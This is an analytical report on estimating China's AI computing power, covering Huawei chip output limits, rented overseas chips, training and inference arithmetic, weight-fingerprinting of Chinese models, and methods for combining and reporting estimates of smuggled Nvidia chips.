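Chinese-designed chips are the largest group in China, but many contain foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

In a teardown, engineers open the chip's package and photograph the silicon. Makers often mark their dies. If a die is unmarked, engineers can still find evidence of its origin by measuring its transistor spacing and wiring structure under an electron microscope and comparing them with samples from known factories. One chip is enough to show that Huawei used TSMC dies. To estimate what share of its chips contain them, analysts would need to open a larger sample from different months.

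Foreign parts help explain why estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production differ so much. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimated 800,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Knowing the parts also lets analysts set a limit on output:

chips ≤ the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

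A 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Ten million stacks would be enough for at most 1.25 million 910Cs, even if Huawei had dies for more.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei made about 600,000 of the older 910B and 650,000 of the 910C in 2024 and 2025. If a 910B takes four stacks of memory, these chips used about 7.6 million stacks. That would leave at least 2.4 million in the stockpile, enough for another 300,000 of the 910C, if Huawei could get all of it. Epoch AI expects 430,000, but it also counts memory smuggled in 2025.

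Dies are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei's planned output needs at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from SMIC, the main Chinese chip foundry. SMIC could process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025.

The design of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, also suggests that the company expected to rely more on SMIC. The chip's two logic dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 26 percent of the larger ones.

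A production limit based on the supply of one part fails if the maker designs around that part. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 chips in 2026, half its output, with a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. An analyst who had assumed that every chip needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have estimated only the other 750,000. The chips with slower memory have only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so they are less useful for generating text.

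### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. US officials previously advised that export controls didn't apply to this service, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Rented chips are the hardest part of China's total to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the compute that would be left for Chinese customers after subtracting what American AI laboratories rent, so it is a limit rather than a likely value. The article describes 670,000 as more plausible if press reports are accurate.

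A single contract can be large enough to change the estimate. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. If they are all Blackwells, they amount to about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of ChinaTalk's median for all rented chips. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has looked for clusters of at least 8,000 processors in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

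Chinese companies can probably use this capacity for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with data centres abroad, but a company can copy its data to one overseas site and train the whole model there, so the distance to China hardly matters. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites people familiar with the work who say that both companies already train models in Southeast Asia.

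Rented access can also disappear quickly when the rules change, while a company that owns its chips keeps them. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, although existing leases aren't affected. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule on remote access gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days to get a licence.

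The rule may make rented compute easier to estimate. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters will be expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. Those records could still miss a lot of rented compute. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites would have 14,000 chips while staying below the threshold of about 750 at each site.

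Analysts must also avoid counting a chip as both smuggled and rented. Megaspeed, for example, leases capacity to Alibaba. If some of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find were in Megaspeed's other data centres, those chips may belong in the rented count and would not be in China.

### How large a model the chips could train

The number of operations available for training is

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

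Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose an actor has 10,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster and runs them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. Much training uses 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. The cluster then supplies

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

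Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Two are for the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the actor could train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 26 trillion tokens. This assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

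Most leading Chinese models instead use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion at a time. The formula should use the active parameters, which makes a great difference:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Days on 10,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
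| Dense example | 200 billion | 26 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 |

The same cluster could therefore train V4-Pro three times in 90 days. These figures cover only the main training run, and developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs and later training.

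The 40 percent figure is slightly optimistic compared with DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours for V3, which implies that it achieved about 33 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that rate, the 90 days would supply 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

### How many copies the chips could run

After training, the actor could use the same 10,000 H100s to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold a copy and still have room for the text that users are working on. The cluster has 1,250 servers, so it could run 1,250 copies.

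Each copy can serve many users at once, so the cluster can handle many more simultaneous conversations than it has copies. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the whole cluster produces 8 billion an hour, or 2.2 million a second. If each conversation needs 50 tokens a second, the cluster could handle about 44,000 at once, or 36 per server.

A test on older hardware achieved nearly eight times ChinaTalk's rate. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), engineers ran V4-Flash on four AMD MI250 accelerators, which together count as less than one H100e. Handling 64 requests at a time, the accelerators produced 1,327 tokens a second, or about 6 million an hour per H100e.

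This is probably because V4-Flash activates only 13 billion parameters per token and the AMD accelerators have almost as much memory bandwidth as H100s. If we compare the chips by bandwidth instead, the rate falls to about 1.3 million tokens an hour per H100. The engineers also left out the time needed to admit new requests, so a public service would be slower. An estimate of running copies should therefore state which model it assumes, and it could easily be several times too high or too low.

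### What a recovered model file shows

Investigators may find a model as well as hardware, for example on a seized drive. They can't count models the way they count chips, because copying a file takes almost no effort. Even at one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would fit on a single two-terabyte drive.

One file proves that its owner had the model, but it puts no upper limit on the number of copies. The estimators for serial numbers and overlapping lists don't help, because copies are identical and an owner can make a thousand more in an afternoon. Unlike seizing servers, seizing a file takes nothing away from an owner who has a backup. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of copies. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 had 10.9 million downloads from one website by September 2025, but some users will have deleted the file and others will have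 copied it many times. The useful limit is the number of copies that can run at once, which depends on the hardware.

Investigators can count the model's parameters from the file, and the accompanying settings usually show how many are active for each token. With these counts and the number of training tokens, they can calculate the minimum number of operations used to train the model. The file doesn't contain the number of training tokens, so they need the developer's figure or a cautious guess based on how well the model performs.

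Whoever holds the file may not have done that training. A company can download a public model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. DeepSeek started from its V3 model to make R1. It put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which at $2 per chip-hour would buy only 5 percent of the chip-hours V3 needed.

The simplest test of whether one model descends from another compares their parameters position by position. The correlation should be close to zero if the models began from different random values, typically within about 0.001 for a million parameters. If one is a lightly retrained copy of the other, it will be close to one. Someone could hide the connection by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, so a careful tester tries to match the units first.

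Another test looks for the random numbers that filled the model before training. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and their order also depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered these traces from published models and searched for the seed and type of chip that would reproduce them.

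The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck. They expected the best chance match to be about 8 standard deviations above the average. For six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, the best matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average, and all pointed to Blackwell chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

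The researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro began from the same seed, and suggest that K3.1-Pro may be a further-trained version of K3. If so, counting two full training runs would overstate Moonshot's use of compute. A shared seed isn't conclusive, though, because a laboratory might use the same seed every time out of habit.

The match identifies the type of chip that generated the starting values. The same chips probably did the training, but the researchers acknowledge they haven't proved it. They also can't tell where the chips were, because a company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would produce the same evidence as one that smuggled them into China.

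### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 57 days on that many chips and cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but he published no evidence for this.

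Both claims could be true, though many people treated them as contradictory. DeepSeek's figure is for one training run, while Wang's is for DeepSeek's total holdings. With 50,000 H100s, DeepSeek could have done the same work in a little over two days. The V3 run therefore shows that DeepSeek had access to at least 2,048 chips, but it provides almost no evidence of how many more it had.

ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their training compute, because low figures make them look efficient and draw less attention from export-control officials. It therefore multiplies DeepSeek's reported chip-hours by 1.5. Unemployment Labs' calculation from V3's size and number of training tokens gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which supports the disclosed number. This check is only partial because the token count comes from DeepSeek, although anyone can confirm the model's size from the file.

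The argument is now about Blackwells, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China. According to a December 2025 report cited in The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, smugglers took servers apart to bring Blackwells in for DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew and gave no number of chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

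DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment. There is also evidence that it had less need than its rivals to smuggle chips. Jacobs cites people with knowledge of its operations who say it stockpiled enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek tested part of V4's design on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the test doesn't show which chips it used for training.

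The traces in V4's files are the best public evidence on this point. They make it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and a stock of older chips can't explain them. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range from 750 to 6,000. Its central estimates for the five training runs it examined, at four companies, total 6,600 to 9,250. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 Blackwells into China in 2025, so the five runs would need only about 5 to 7 percent of them.

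The remaining disagreement is about where DeepSeek's Blackwells were. If they were in Inner Mongolia, as the US official said, DeepSeek probably held at least 2,000 smuggled chips. If it rented them abroad, V4 is evidence of how much compute DeepSeek could use, but it doesn't raise the estimate of China's holdings.

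## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

Epoch AI made two estimates of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median is 530,000 H100e in the estimate based on known cases and 700,000 H100e in the one based on the Chinese resale market. The method used to combine them into a single figure changes the median slightly and the interval around it much more.

### Merging two estimates

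Epoch AI drew a random total from each of two models, averaged them with more weight on the known cases, and repeated this many times. The result was a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI doesn't state the weights, but a 60–40 split gives almost the same result if the draws are independent.

Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. Epoch AI points out that it also raises the median, because both models allow for a few very large totals. For instance, if the draws are 200,000 and 1.8 million, their average is 1 million, but their geometric mean is only 600,000, which is three times the lower draw and a third of the higher one.

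Another method pools the estimates using ratios and gives more weight to the more precise one. Let L be the natural logarithm of an estimate's median and σ the standard error of that logarithm. If the errors are lognormal, σ is the logarithm of the interval's top divided by its bottom, divided by 3.29. That gives 0.66 for the known cases and 0.70 for the resale market. If the errors are also independent, the pooled values are

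L = (L₁/σ₁² + L₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The pooled median is about 600,000 H100e, with an interval from 270,000 to 1.3 million. Treating one estimate as a Bayesian prior and the other as new data would give the same answer. Simon allows for such priors, which concentrate around an estimate from another method.

A mixture takes half its draws from one model and half from the other and puts them all in one list, without averaging them.

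| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known cases alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 9 |
| Resale market alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 10 |
| Average of draws (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Pooled, independent errors | 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million | 5 |
| Pooled, partly shared errors | 600,000 | 230,000–1.6 million | 7 |
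| Mixture | 610,000 | 200,000–1.9 million | 10 |

Pooling is right if both models are sound and their errors are unrelated. Averaging independent draws relies on the same condition to narrow the interval. The mixture suits an analyst who thinks one of the models is right but can't tell which, so agreement between the models doesn't narrow the interval.

### Errors that both estimates share

Five of the 12 known smuggling cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, but they make up only about 3 percent of the alleged computing power. A much larger overlap is possible between the Super Micro servers and those in the Financial Times investigation.

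Both models also depend on what reporters and investigators could see, so they could miss companies that secretly smuggle chips for their own use. Epoch AI allows for such gaps in both models, but with rough guesses. Both models also rely on reports that many of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. If fewer were Blackwells than reported, both estimates in H100e are too high.

Pooling can allow for this. For two equally precise estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the pooled variance is

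σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Combining the estimates halves the variance if their errors are independent and leaves it unchanged if the errors are fully shared. The row for partly shared errors assumes a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but zero is hard to defend. The mixture is the safer choice because the most important input, the detection rate, comes from data on other crimes.

### Figures that measure something else

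Before combining two estimates, an analyst has to check that they cover the same quantity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The firm didn't publish a chip count. If the figure covers only the chips' own rated power, as Tom's Hardware assumed, it would mean 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That is between 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's range.

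However, if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of each server and the cooling, it corresponds to only about 900,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Some of the hardware may also have arrived in 2026. The estimate can't go into an average until SemiAnalysis explains the conversion, but it is a reason not to trust a low upper limit.

Other figures need to be traced to their source. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million chips in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's April report gives 466,000, with an upper limit of 1.1 million. The two million figure may be a mistake or may come from later work. Either way, it wouldn't be independent of Epoch AI's estimate.

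An estimate for one smuggling route shouldn't be averaged with an estimate for all routes. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China's recorded server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 exceeded Malaysia's recorded exports by about $3.2 billion. If the whole gap were due to smuggling, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each. Epoch AI's total for all routes should already include those chips, so adding them would count them twice.

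Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion at under half a percent "in recent court cases". A share based on court cases leaves out any diversion that hasn't reached a court, so it is compatible with a larger estimate of total diversion.

### What a new case should change

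A newly found old shipment usually just moves chips from the undetected part of the total to the detected part, as with Greg Lui's.

Gupta's *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center* describes a Blackwell rack that a company in Shanghai had offered as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, as Bloomberg reported in November 2026. Reporters checked the serial number in a public warranty database and matched it to a model made by the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte. Gigabyte then traced the equipment to a shipment it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. The rack's 72 chips amount to about 180 H100e. Finding them shouldn't raise Epoch AI's estimate, and if the rack entered China in 2026, it isn't part of the 2025 total.

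Better evidence about a known case can change the estimated share of the alleged chips that arrived. Grunewald writes that OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. This makes it more likely that most of them went elsewhere. If all of them reached China, the simple calculation from known cases rises from 610,000 to about 725,000 H100e, at the same detection rate of 25 percent.

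The number of new cases also matters, but only compared with the number the analyst expected. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the total is high / chance if it is low)

Suppose the total is either 400,000 or 1.2 million H100e, with even odds. The analyst expects an average of one large new case a year if the lower total is right and two if the higher one is. If cases come to light at random, a year's news changes the odds like this:

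| Large new cases | Chance if total is 400,000 | Chance if total is 1.2 million | New probability of 1.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 42% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | 75% |

A single new case therefore lowers the estimate slightly, because a year with only one is more typical of the lower total.

Very large cases can raise the estimate by ruling out low totals. For example, Alice Huang's network allegedly moved 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, which would amount to nearly 240,000 H100e. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If it proved true, those chips and the middle estimate for Super Micro would total about 350,000 H100e. Removing every total below that from the mixture would raise its median from 610,000 to about 730,000.

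The median would rise further if a higher total made finding a network of that size more likely. If the chance of finding one is proportional to the total, the new median is about 1 million.

Some new reports should hardly change the estimate. Internal documents list $13.3 billion in Megaspeed agreements for Nvidia hardware and computing services, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026). That total is almost three times the value of the company's recorded imports. But it includes loans and advance payments, and Reuters couldn't establish how many of the deals went through. The documents also don't show that any hardware reached China.

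The more likely a search was to find hidden equipment, the more strongly a failure to find any suggests that there is none. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's Malaysian sites had found no evidence of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). He also said that Nvidia stopped shipments after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some of the boxes. If such a visit had a 30 percent chance of exposing a real diversion, a clean result would lower a 50 percent probability of diversion only to 41 percent. Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

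### Words for probability and confidence

Readers interpret words such as "likely" differently, so American intelligence agencies use fixed ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, sets them out:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
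| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100e. Its interval implies a probability of about 94 percent, just below the threshold for that term, and the mixture implies about 85 percent. The method of combining estimates can also change which term applies. The probability that the total exceeded 1 million H100e is 15 percent ("very unlikely") if we pool the estimates as independent, but 24 percent ("unlikely") with the mixture. An analyst should therefore report the probability alongside the term.

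Confidence is how far the analyst trusts the evidence and reasoning behind a probability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. This rule hasn't solved the problem. According to a 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, the agencies never agreed on what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence mean, and most analysts seem to default to "moderate". The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them.

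The paper also points out that some combinations make no sense, such as having low confidence in the evidence but saying that an invasion is almost certain. For a numerical estimate, the best solution is to make the interval wide enough to reflect doubts about the evidence and to explain those doubts in words. ChinaTalk explains its doubts clearly, but its interval doesn't fully reflect them. It says its figure for China's total compute is probably right only to within a factor of ten, yet the top of its 90% interval is less than three times the bottom.

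### A form for reporting

ODNI also requires analysts to state the assumptions a judgment depends on, what follows if they are wrong, what evidence would change the judgment, and how it differs from earlier ones. A short form can cover all four points.

The form should list confirmed items separately from the estimate. For smuggled chips, the best-confirmed item is the Hao Global case. The Houston company and its founder pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. That would buy about 4,600 chips at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid. But the sum includes failed attempts, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as delivered, so the lower bound should use 1,776 for this case.

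| Item | Entry for smuggled AI chips |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity and date | Computing power physically smuggled into China by 31 December 2025, in H100e. Excludes rented chips and seizures in transit. |
| Confirmed floor | About 1,800, from a guilty plea. Deliveries that US prosecutors specifically allege would raise this to about 30,000. |
| Central estimate | About 600,000 |
| 90% interval | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
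| Most important assumption | About a quarter of smuggled computing power had become public by April 2026. In the calculation from known cases, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and 80% gives 190,000. |
| Quality of the evidence | Few allegations have been tested in court. The detection rate comes from other crimes, and the two estimates share some sources. |
| Change from earlier estimates | Slightly lower and less certain than Epoch AI's, because the mixture gives no credit for agreement between its two models. |
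| What would change it | Delivery records for the alleged 240,000 chips, a full count of Megaspeed's hardware, or random inspections of declared buyers |

The count of Megaspeed's hardware may come first. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the census found that every imported chip was outside China, the simple estimate from known cases would fall to 430,000 H100e. If it found that all 50,000 missing chips had gone to China, the estimate would be about 790,000 at the same detection rate. Megaspeed is paying for the census, so outsiders would need to check a random sample of the machines before relying on it.
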